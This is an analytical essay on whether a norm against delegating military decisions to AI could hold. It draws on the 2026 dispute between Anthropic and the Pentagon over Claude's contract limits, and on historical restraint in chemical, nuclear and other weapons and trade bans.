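The United States has gone further and penalized a company for refusing to allow a form of delegation. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two limits in its contracts. They barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the later appeals ruling. The first limit was a norm against delegation, while the second mainly concerned privacy.

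In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". No US law bans autonomous weapons, and the department's directive allows them after a review, so accepting would have let the department use Claude in them. Anthropic refused on 26 February. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), it argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

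On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

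Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026), *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not leave the armed forces without advanced AI.

### Should a supplier decide what the military may do?

The government objects that elected officials and the law, not suppliers, should decide what the armed forces may do. A company that makes missiles does not get to approve their targets. If each AI company could set its own limits, commanders would have to check private contracts as well as the laws of war, and voters could not remove the executives who wrote those contracts. Someone who thought Congress should ban autonomous weapons could still object to a company imposing that limit on its own.

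Officials also doubted that they could rely on Claude. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, pointed out in a memorandum that Anthropic could change the model's guardrails. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". But Anthropic trains every new version of Claude, so the department would depend on the company's choices with each upgrade.

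This is a good reason for the department to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, because a company that uses Claude to write its marketing does not endanger a military operation. Government lawyers also argued in court that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to inspect as it would inspect hardware. That is true of every supplier's models, including those of companies that accept "all lawful uses".

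### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation under the narrower law. Semafor notes that the Pentagon remained free to hire other contractors. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. She found that the government wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticizing official policy and had no real basis for fearing sabotage. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that Lin pointed out the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic after calling it a risk. The ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

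Michael posted on X within days that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, was still in force, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could review it.

On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this wording implied hostile intent. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulating something simply means controlling it skilfully, so the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly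 restricted model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it and concluded that the law concerned deception and subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, raises the concern that the ruling could be used to pressure government contractors in general.

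The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but concluded that the department had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a supplier may argue publicly against autonomous weapons but risks exclusion if it writes that view into its contracts.

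The government did not have to detect anything, because Anthropic refused openly. When the probability of detection, *p*, is 1, a penalty only has to exceed what the firm would lose by giving in, whereas a regulator that catches one breach in four needs a penalty four times the gain. A government can therefore punish firms more easily for openly keeping a norm than for secretly breaking it. Anthropic still did not drop its limits. It may have acted on principle, expected to win in court, or thought its reputation was worth more than the contracts.

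The government penalized a company for insisting on a stricter rule than the government's own. Hegseth demanded freedom to use Claude for anything lawful, and the department's directive still called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the dispute does not show that the Pentagon planned to let Claude choose whom to kill.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

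## Did retaliation in kind hold back nuclear and chemical weapons?

The argument that nothing can sustain a norm against delegation depends on the claim that states left nuclear and chemical weapons unused because they feared the same weapons in return. If so, there is no precedent for a norm that stops states from using a powerful weapon when they don't fear retaliation in kind. But if states also spared enemies who could not respond in kind, restraint must have had other causes, and some of them might apply to AI.

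### Where fear of retaliation fits best

The strongest evidence comes from Europe in the Second World War. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all had stocks of gas and were fighting for survival, yet they did not use it against one another's armies. Both sides had warned that they would retaliate in kind. Hermann Ochsner, the general who commanded Germany's chemical troops, wrote that Hitler decided against large-scale gas warfare mainly because he feared the Allies would use gas on Germany itself (cited in Allison, Herzog and Sukin, *Too brutal for war*, 2026).

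The choice of victims also supports the view that fear of retaliation in kind deterred attacks. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, Japan gassed Chinese troops from 1937, and Iraq began using gas against Iran in the 1980s. In each case, the victims had little or no gas of their own at the time. The United States dropped its atomic bombs on Japan, which had none, and no state has ever used one against a nuclear-armed enemy.

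The First World War is harder to explain by the fear of retaliation. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, although Britain and France had chemical industries and every reason to retaliate. They did, and gas became routine on the Western Front, which shows that retaliation in kind can spread a forbidden practice as well as prevent it. German commanders may have expected a long lead, since their country's chemical industry was the largest in the world. But even after both sides had gas, the threat of further gas attacks stopped neither from using it.

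### Morrow's record of twentieth-century wars

The broadest test of reciprocity is James Morrow's study of the laws of war, which found that one side's violations usually led to violations by the other. Draft chapters in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), the papers of a law seminar at New York University, explain how the study worked. For the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991, Morrow and his assistants rated how each country treated each of its enemies in nine areas: aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, declarations of war and the wounded. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners are therefore separate cases.

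The team scored how serious and how frequent the violations were, and Morrow combined the scores into four levels, from full compliance to noncompliance. Of the 947 cases left after excluding most of those the team had to fill in by assumption, 41% showed full compliance and 6% noncompliance. Enemies tended to behave alike, with the two sides no more than one level apart in more than 90% of cases.

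Treaties strengthened this pattern. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded to the other's conduct 28% to 162% more strongly than in other cases. Morrow argues that this happens because ratification shows each side which rules the other accepts, so both know what counts as a breach and expect a response. Morrow adds in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) that democracies comply more once they have ratified a treaty, while ratification alone does not change how other governments behave.

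*Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's later book, reports that about 4% of Western prisoners died in German camps during the Second World War, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. Reciprocity is surely not the whole explanation, since the Nazis regarded Slavs as racially inferior and planned to starve millions of them.

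Chemical and biological weapons had the best record of compliance of the areas Morrow compared, and the treatment of civilians had the worst. Morrow attributes the difference to how easily individual soldiers can break each rule. Any armed soldier can shoot a civilian, and the enemy can't easily tell whether a commander ordered it. Soldiers can't fire gas shells until commanders issue them, so a gas attack is plainly the state's decision. This may be one reason fear of retaliation restrained the use of gas but not the bombing of cities, which escalated after German crews hit London by mistake. Delegation to AI looks more like the mistreatment of civilians than the use of gas, because any officer can delegate by approving an AI's targets without examining them, whatever the army's policy.

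Morrow acknowledges that the data cannot show how often reciprocity succeeds. When both sides comply, they may fear retaliation, or they may not want to break the rule anyway. The good record on gas is especially hard to interpret because the team assumed that every country could have produced chemical weapons, and recorded full compliance wherever specialist histories mentioned no use. A short war between two poor countries that had never owned chemical weapons therefore counts as full compliance.

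### Restraint without a threat in kind

Wars in which only one side had the weapon are a better test. *Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald, 1996) lists several. The United States had a near-monopoly on nuclear weapons for about ten years after 1945, but did not use them in crises over Berlin, Korea, the Taiwanese-held islands of Quemoy and Matsu, or Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces besieged the French. Later, the United States did not use them in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* adds that Britain did not use them against Argentina in the 1982 Falklands War.

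American leaders had several reasons for not using nuclear weapons. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to treat small nuclear weapons like any other weapon. Price and Tannenwald find that hostile public opinion worried them more than any material danger. In the 1958 crisis over Quemoy and Matsu, State Department officials estimated how many civilians a nuclear attack on Chinese forces would kill, which may have made Dulles less willing to order one. By 1991 a senior official reportedly dismissed the nuclear option by saying, "We just don't do things like that." Price and Tannenwald accept that less principled reasons also mattered, including a shortage of bombs, doubts about their military effect, and luck.

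Korea and Vietnam are weaker evidence than the Falklands and Iraq, because the Soviet Union might have retaliated for a nuclear strike. It tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, was allied with China and North Korea, and later armed North Vietnam. In the earlier numerical example, a chance of nuclear retaliation above 0.5% was enough to deter a strike, and American leaders could hardly be sure that the risk of a Soviet response was lower than that. Neither Argentina nor Iraq had an ally likely to fight a nuclear war on its behalf. But Britain and the United States won both wars quickly with conventional weapons, so they gave up little by not using nuclear ones.

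The list for gas includes the Spanish Civil War, Korea, France's wars in Indochina and Algeria, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Some of these are open to dispute. American forces in Vietnam used tear gas and herbicides, though not lethal gas, and Soviet forces may have used chemical weapons against Afghan civilians.

The strongest chemical evidence that restraint did not depend on retaliation comes from the war in the Pacific. Japanese soldiers were defending islands from caves and tunnels, and even the most cautious assessments of American tests concluded that gas would work against them. Neither country had ratified the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using gas, so mutual ratification cannot explain why the United States did not use it. But Price and Tannenwald go too far when they say there was no threat of retaliation. Japan had gas and had used it in China, and until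 May 1945 an American gas attack might have led Germany to use its own gas in Europe.

Three weeks after Germany surrendered, General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against Japanese defenders. The timing is consistent with deterrence, since Germany could no longer retaliate, and the proposal suggests that even the country's most senior soldier was willing to consider gas. One explanation, from research on moral trade-offs, is that people may set aside a strong prohibition when it conflicts with another duty, such as saving their own soldiers' lives. President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, and it kept that promise after his death. But Japan surrendered before the planned invasion, so nobody knows whether the United States would still have kept it after heavy losses there.

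### Was gas worth using?

The historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* that modern armies gave up gas because high explosives work better. If he is right, they didn't need the threat of retaliation to keep them from using it. A gas mask with filters costs about $270 and a protective suit slightly less, whereas only heavy armour can protect against explosives. Gas is also less deadly than many people imagine. When members of a Japanese cult released about five litres of sarin, a nerve agent, on the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995, they killed 12 people. On a battlefield, lingering gas also hinders the army that fired it, a serious drawback for forces that rely on moving fast.

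If Devereaux is right, a country had almost nothing to gain from using gas, so even a feeble threat would have been enough to deter it. Devereaux doubts that Stalin would have refrained from using a war-winning weapon when German troops were close to Moscow. Gas is more useful to weak armies fighting static battles against unprotected enemies, as Iraq did in the 1980s and Syria did more recently. Countries without gas usually had few masks either, which is another possible explanation for the choice of victims. Devereaux points out that great powers that refuse to ban landmines have been willing to destroy their chemical stockpiles.

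Price and Tannenwald reply that military experts never agreed that gas was useless. They say it would have been very useful at Dunkirk, on D-Day and in the Pacific islands, and they warn against concluding that a weapon was useless just because nobody used it. D-Day is especially hard for Devereaux to explain. Allied soldiers crowded onto beaches were an unusually good target for gas, but Ochsner recalled that Allied air superiority had made the possible consequences for Germany "incalculable". In that case, fear of retaliation explains German restraint better than low usefulness does.

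The political scientist Jeffrey Legro proposed a different explanation in 1995. Legro compared three rules made before the Second World War to limit submarine attacks, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas. Only the rule on gas held, and Legro concluded that military culture best explained the difference. Armed forces were more likely to break a rule when the forbidden method suited the way they already expected to fight, and gas did not suit the armies of the time. Price and Tannenwald answer that soldiers often resist new weapons but rarely refuse to use them at all. They believe the stigma attached to gas kept armies from making it a normal part of their training. States had begun to outlaw gas in 1899, before they had gas shells. In Price and Tannenwald's view, norms help shape what states consider to be in their interests.

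Legro's explanation is discouraging for a norm against delegation. Armies never built their plans around gas, but every US combatant command already uses the Maven targeting software. Officers who train with such tools will probably come to depend on them.

### A statistical test and its data

In 2019 three political scientists used the data Morrow had collected with Hyeran Jo to test whether norms or deterrence better explained why states capable of using chemical weapons had not done so in wars with other states. They concluded that norms were the better explanation.

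A published critique found that the 222 cases of chemical weapons use the researchers had reported were entries for one country fighting another, whether or not it used gas. Only 29 entries recorded major violations, and the critique rejected six of those as chemical attacks. Some of the six concerned biological weapons or banned bullets. The remaining 23 entries came from four wars, including 18 from the First World War.

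There have been too few wars for statistics to reliably separate the effect of a norm from other changes since 1918, such as faster-moving armies. The critics also objected that the test assumed any capable state would use gas unless a norm or a threat stopped it, when gas may not have been worth using. They did their own count of first uses between 1900 and 2019 and found that gas had become rare in wars between states but remained common in conflicts within states. Rebels and civilians seldom have gas to retaliate with or masks to protect them, so this pattern fits both deterrence and the possibility that gas is of little use against armies with masks.

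### Would the public object?

Public opinion helped restrain Eisenhower, but it may not be a reliable barrier. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans how they would destroy a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. About 19% preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely to succeed as a conventional one, but just over half did when it had a 90% chance of success and the conventional strike had only 45%. Press and colleagues concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons.

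People who opposed a nuclear strike seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Some restraint towards non-nuclear enemies may therefore still depend on the threat of nuclear attack, although the attack would come later and from another state. Fear of setting a precedent is a much weaker reason to avoid delegating decisions to AI, because a government that expects its rivals to delegate anyway has little to lose by setting one.

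Later experiments have produced mixed evidence about how strong the aversion is. In 2017 Sagan and Valentino reported that a majority of Americans would support a nuclear strike that killed 2 million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that the scenario included no advice from military leaders, and that foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a real proposal. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found, in experiments that varied the same scenario, that people's choices depend heavily on the context and the individual.

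Foreign opinion may not be much of a barrier either. In survey experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, people were no less supportive when an allied or partner country used nuclear weapons than when their own did. Between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use by a foreign country. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons. A 1950 US National Security Council paper, cited by Schwartz (2024), had instead predicted that people abroad would be more critical of an American nuclear war than Americans would be.

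Allison and colleagues found much stronger aversion. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to choose between pairs of possible attacks on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. They randomly varied the weapon, the number of deaths and the chance of success (65% or 95%). People chose nuclear strikes only 32.7% of the time. When the nuclear strike was more likely to succeed, 76% still chose the non-nuclear one. With deaths and chance of success held equal, people chose chemical and biological weapons only slightly more often than nuclear weapons.

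The difference from the 2013 results may partly reflect the wider choice of weapons. But China and Russia also have nuclear weapons, so some people may have rejected a nuclear strike because they feared one in return. The experiment did not include a country without nuclear weapons as a target for comparison. For enemies that cannot retaliate, the other surveys give little reason to think that public disapproval alone would stop a president.

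### Syria and Ukraine

In two recent wars, the victims of gas attacks could not retaliate in kind. In August 2013 Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus. The American Legion (2013) observed that gas attacks pushed the United States towards action when more than 100,000 casualties had not, whereas the Reagan administration had played down Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s. President Obama threatened conventional air strikes. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possessing such weapons, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

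A threat of ordinary force had therefore achieved a good deal, but the restraint did not last. Syrian forces went on using chlorine, and they used sarin again in 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base that year, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. The strikes were brief and did not threaten the government's survival, so they probably hurt it less than losing ground in the civil war would have.

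Ukraine also has no chemical weapons, and its long front of trenches is the sort of place where gas should be useful. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of fortified positions. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that such attacks had become common. By then, Ukraine had attributed three deaths directly to the gas, and there was no public evidence that Russia had used nerve agents or mustard gas on the front. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

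The low usefulness of deadlier agents could explain part of this pattern, because an irritant can already force soldiers into the open, where drones and artillery will kill them. It is less clear why Russia would avoid deadlier agents when Ukraine could not respond with its own. Russia may have feared more Western aid to Ukraine or the loss of support from China and India, neither of which is retaliation in kind.

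### How much of the premise survives

The threat of retaliation in kind encouraged restraint, particularly between Germany and the Allies and between the nuclear powers, but other threats also mattered. In 1991 Iraq had gas and did not use it against the American-led coalition. The United States had warned Saddam Hussein of terrible consequences if he did, without promising to respond with gas. This shows that a penalty need not match the offence, but it doesn't prove that milder sanctions work, because American officials let Iraq worry about a nuclear response.

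A defender of the premise could make the weaker claim that, without a threat in kind, states have held back only when they had little to lose by doing so. The United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan accepted defeat without using nuclear weapons, which is some evidence against this claim too. But neither country's survival was at stake, and each had reason to fear the other's response. Israel's restraint in 1973 is harder to reconcile with the claim, because Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons and faced a surprise attack by Egypt and Syria. But it recovered within days using conventional forces.

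None of these governments had to give up an advantage in every battle to keep the norm, but an army might have to if it had people examine each target while its enemy let AI choose its targets.

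## Have bans on profitable conduct lasted without retaliation in kind?

An army in that position would give up an advantage every day it kept the norm, so its problem is more like giving up a profitable trade than leaving a bomb in storage. Governments have tried to stop profitable conduct in four well-documented cases: the Atlantic slave trade, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gene-edited babies and anti-personnel landmines. Retaliating in kind would have been a poor punishment in all four. Britain could not have hurt Brazil by importing slaves of its own. A country that answered a neighbour's ozone-destroying chemicals with more of the same would have damaged its own ozone layer too. Nobody can punish a scientist by editing more embryos, and a mine buried in Finland does Russia no harm unless Russian soldiers cross the border.

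### The Atlantic slave trade

Britain had more to lose than any other country from ending the slave trade. Its ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies, which relied on slave labour, produced 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament abolished the British trade in 1807 anyway, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to make other countries stop. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

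Punishing other countries, through naval patrols, courts and diplomacy, took 0.05% of national income, less than 3% of that cost. Most of the rest came from business that Britain gave up, such as the slave trade (0.55%) and exports to its West Indian colonies (0.54%), and from higher sugar prices. (The items that Kaufmann and Pape list add up to 1.95%, so some of them probably overlap.) In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in competing slave economies. A state that kept people in charge of its decisions while its rivals handed theirs to AI would face the same kind of loss.

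The sanction was the seizure of slave ships, and for decades it worked badly. International law protected foreign merchant ships in peacetime, so the Royal Navy could search them only if their governments agreed. France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil promised to end the trade but resisted searches, and slavers changed flags. The historian Leslie Bethell estimates in *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)* that traders brought at least 750,000 Africans into Brazil during the 1830s and 1840s, nearly all of that time in breach of both a treaty and Brazilian law. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarizes new research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, reports that the patrols occupied more than 14% of the British fleet at their peak. They captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, but at best they reduced the trade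 only modestly.

In 1850, British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Within months Brazil passed a new law against the trade and enforced it. Bethell gives most of the credit to British pressure. *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850* (Needell 2002) explains that other historians have pointed to slaveholders' fears of revolt and yellow fever. If those fears mattered much, Brazil acted partly because the trade endangered Brazil itself.

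Britain was far more cautious with stronger countries. It backed down in disputes with the United States over ship searches in 1841 and 1858, and slavers could avoid searches by flying the American flag until the United States agreed to them in 1862, during its civil war. Cuba, the last large market, banned slave imports in 1867.

This was third-party punishment, meaning punishment by someone the breach did not directly harm, and realists have trouble explaining why Britain paid for it. Kaufmann and Pape reject one possible realist explanation, that Britain had given up slaves itself and wanted to deny them to its competitors. They argue that by the late 1830s almost the only British people who would have gained were West Indian planters, who had lost their political influence, while everyone else would have paid more for sugar.

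Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's campaign against the slave trade to domestic politics. Protestants outside the Church of England, known as Dissenters, saw slavery as one of several national sins for which God would punish England. After the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21% of voters, while the two main parties were usually 4 to 16 percentage points apart, so neither party could safely ignore them. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll", in which politicians adopt a moral cause they don't share to gain votes or legitimacy. Gwee and Tan also find that ideology best explains how members of Parliament voted on the patrols.

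On this account, a government that fears no foreign retaliation may still enforce a costly norm if enough of its voters insist. Kaufmann and Pape doubt that voters will often give up much purely to help foreigners. A norm against handing decisions to AI has an advantage here, because some of the people who want a human to decide their case are voters at home.

### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

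Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Whoever made or used them benefited, while the damage spread around the world. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, set limits on CFCs and now covers many other chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol's main sanction against countries that stayed out was a trade ban. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* explains that after certain deadlines, members could not trade in the controlled chemicals with a non-member unless it was already meeting the treaty's standards. Only 46 countries ratified at first, but they included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Staying out therefore meant losing access to the main suppliers. The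 ban cost members some export sales, but fewer as more countries joined, and by 2009 every country had.

The economist Scott Barrett has long argued that environmental treaties need this kind of threat. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett says a treaty must persuade countries to join, make them comply, and require them to change their behavior substantially. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases failed on all three counts. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target, and its government had given up on meeting the target. Barrett contrasts this with a dispute over American steel tariffs that broke trade rules. In 2003 the European Union prepared tariffs in response on products from politically important American states, including Florida citrus fruit. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones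 took effect. Even a great power can give way to an ordinary trade threat, at least over something as minor as steel tariffs. Barrett warns, though, that trade penalties severe enough to enforce a climate treaty might not be credible.

The Montreal Protocol also helped developing countries comply by giving them extra time and, from 1990, money from a special fund. When a member breaks the rules, a committee first tries to find a friendly solution, much as the managerial school would recommend.

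The ban would have been much harder to keep without good substitutes. The United States had banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, as the OECD notes, and chemical companies could earn money by selling replacements. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's cuts would cost the country about $21 billion, while the benefits would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country took part. In terms of the earlier game, the harm to the United States from its own CFCs exceeded the gain, so it had good reason to stop whatever other countries did. The trade ban mattered more for countries that saw less benefit in joining.

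Delegation to AI has no obvious substitute of this kind. A tool that helped people decide almost as quickly and cheaply as AI would come closest. But if the tool used AI to give advice, automation bias could undo the benefit.

CFCs are also easier to detect than the absence of human judgment. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had begun rising again, which they could tell from air measurements without inspecting factories. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

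### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The children could pass such changes on to their descendants. The Chinese government charged him with "illegal medical practices", and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. In the United States, federal law instead prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would use edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

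The bans may harm patients by delaying a treatment that would have helped them. But governments give up little by imposing these sanctions, because each is restraining people under its own authority. The case is therefore better evidence about firms than about states.

By 2025 three American start-ups hoped to develop embryo editing. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, planned to work on mice and primates before human embryos. Its co-founder Cathy Tie told NPR that the company wanted to give regulators enough evidence to allow the work (Michigan Public, 2025). Another, Preventive, raised about $30 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and says it is not preparing to implant an embryo (Particle News, *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo Editing Startup Preventive*). The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked into working in countries where the practice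 is legal, such as the United Arab Emirates.

Two of the three have since closed. Undark (2026) reports that Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026, and WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that Bootstrap Bio has also stopped operating. This is weak evidence that the ban works, because Tie blamed a conflict between the founders. Being unable to legally sell their main products in the United States probably hurt both companies, though.

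None of the three companies is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so they have challenged the norm without breaking it. But the norm is hardly a taboo, since the companies openly proposed changing the rule and found investors. Editing embryos in a laboratory is a separate matter. *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (IOCB Prague, 2026) describes how researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere did this to study how embryos repair their DNA.

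People have also had little to gain so far by breaking the norm. Palmgren (2025), in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*, stresses that the technology is far from ready for patients. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can already have their embryos tested. If editing became safe and could do things that testing cannot, people would have much more to gain by breaking the norm. Delegation to AI has already reached that stage in many kinds of work.

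### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to make, stockpile, transfer or use anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or steps on them. A child can set one off as easily as a soldier can, and the mines can remain dangerous for decades. They are also cheap and useful to defenders. ICDS, an Estonian research institute, reports that dense minefields helped a Russian defensive line more than 800 km long weaken Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

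The treaty's only real sanction is criticism, and for 25 years that seemed to be enough for most countries. By mid-2025 it had 166 members, though not the United States, Russia or China. Human Rights Watch notes in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that Finland and Poland had each destroyed at least a million mines. Even the United States, which never joined, largely followed the norm. Abramson recounts in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) that in the years after the treaty, the United States produced no new mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002.

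Five of Russia's neighbours left the treaty, and all gave Russia's war in Ukraine as the reason. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving, saying their countries were prepared to use "every necessary measure" to defend themselves. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. Estonia's formal notice referred to "exceptional circumstances". The three Baltic countries completed their exits in December 2025, and Finland and Poland completed theirs in early 2026.

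The treaty gave them a reason to hurry, because a member at war cannot withdraw until the war is over. This rule applied to Ukraine, a member that has used mines since 2022. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, and the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

Countries that left the mine ban treaty faced no material penalty. At their meeting in December 2025, the remaining members expressed "regret", and New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, complained that the wording was too weak. Canada regretted the exits but blamed Russia for them. In the same month, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let American commanders use mines anywhere. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

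A realist would expect states to leave when a powerful neighbour that never accepted the ban becomes more threatening. The five exits fit that prediction well, but the threat alone doesn't explain why Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. The norm also affected how the five left. They gave notice and reasons as the treaty requires, and the Baltic countries plan to lay mines only if fighting starts. About 160 countries remain members, though many are unlikely to be invaded and give up little by staying.

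### The four bans side by side

| Ban | Gain from a breach | Main sanction | Who paid for the sanction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade (Britain, 1807) | Profits for traders and cheap labour for plantations | Seizure of ships, then naval attacks in Brazil | British taxpayers and sailors | Trade flourished for decades, then ended by 1867 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals (1987) | Continued sales and use of a convenient product | Ban on trading the chemicals with non-members | Exporters in member countries | Every country joined by 2009, with some illegal production since |
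| Gene-edited babies | Fame, and possibly a large market later | Prison, or refusal to consider trials | Each government, at little cost | He served three years, and start-ups now seek permission |
| Anti-personnel landmines (1997) | Cheap defence against invasion | Criticism | Almost nobody | 166 members by 2025, then five exits |

The cases refute the strongest version of the argument, that no ban on profitable conduct can hold unless violators fear the same conduct in return. The slave trade and the ozone treaty also show that a different penalty can bring in reluctant countries. But four cases aren't enough to tell whether a ban held because of sanctions or because there was little to gain by breaking it. The ozone treaty had both a trade ban and good substitutes, and nobody knows how well it would have worked with only one.

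None of the four sanctions made an unwilling great power give up something it valued highly. Britain coerced Brazil but not the United States. The largest CFC producers helped create the ozone treaty, and three of the world's strongest armies never joined the mine ban. A norm against handing decisions to AI would face the same limit with the United States and China.

### How delegation scores as a target for arms control

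Scharre and Lamberth, who compared a century of weapons limits, also wrote an earlier, longer and more systematic study, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They argue there that a limit's success depends on whether states want it and whether they can make it work. Whether states want it depends on the weapon's military value compared with its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty, indiscriminate harm and the danger of upsetting a stable political or military order. Whether they can make it work depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it and check on each other, and how many of them have to agree.

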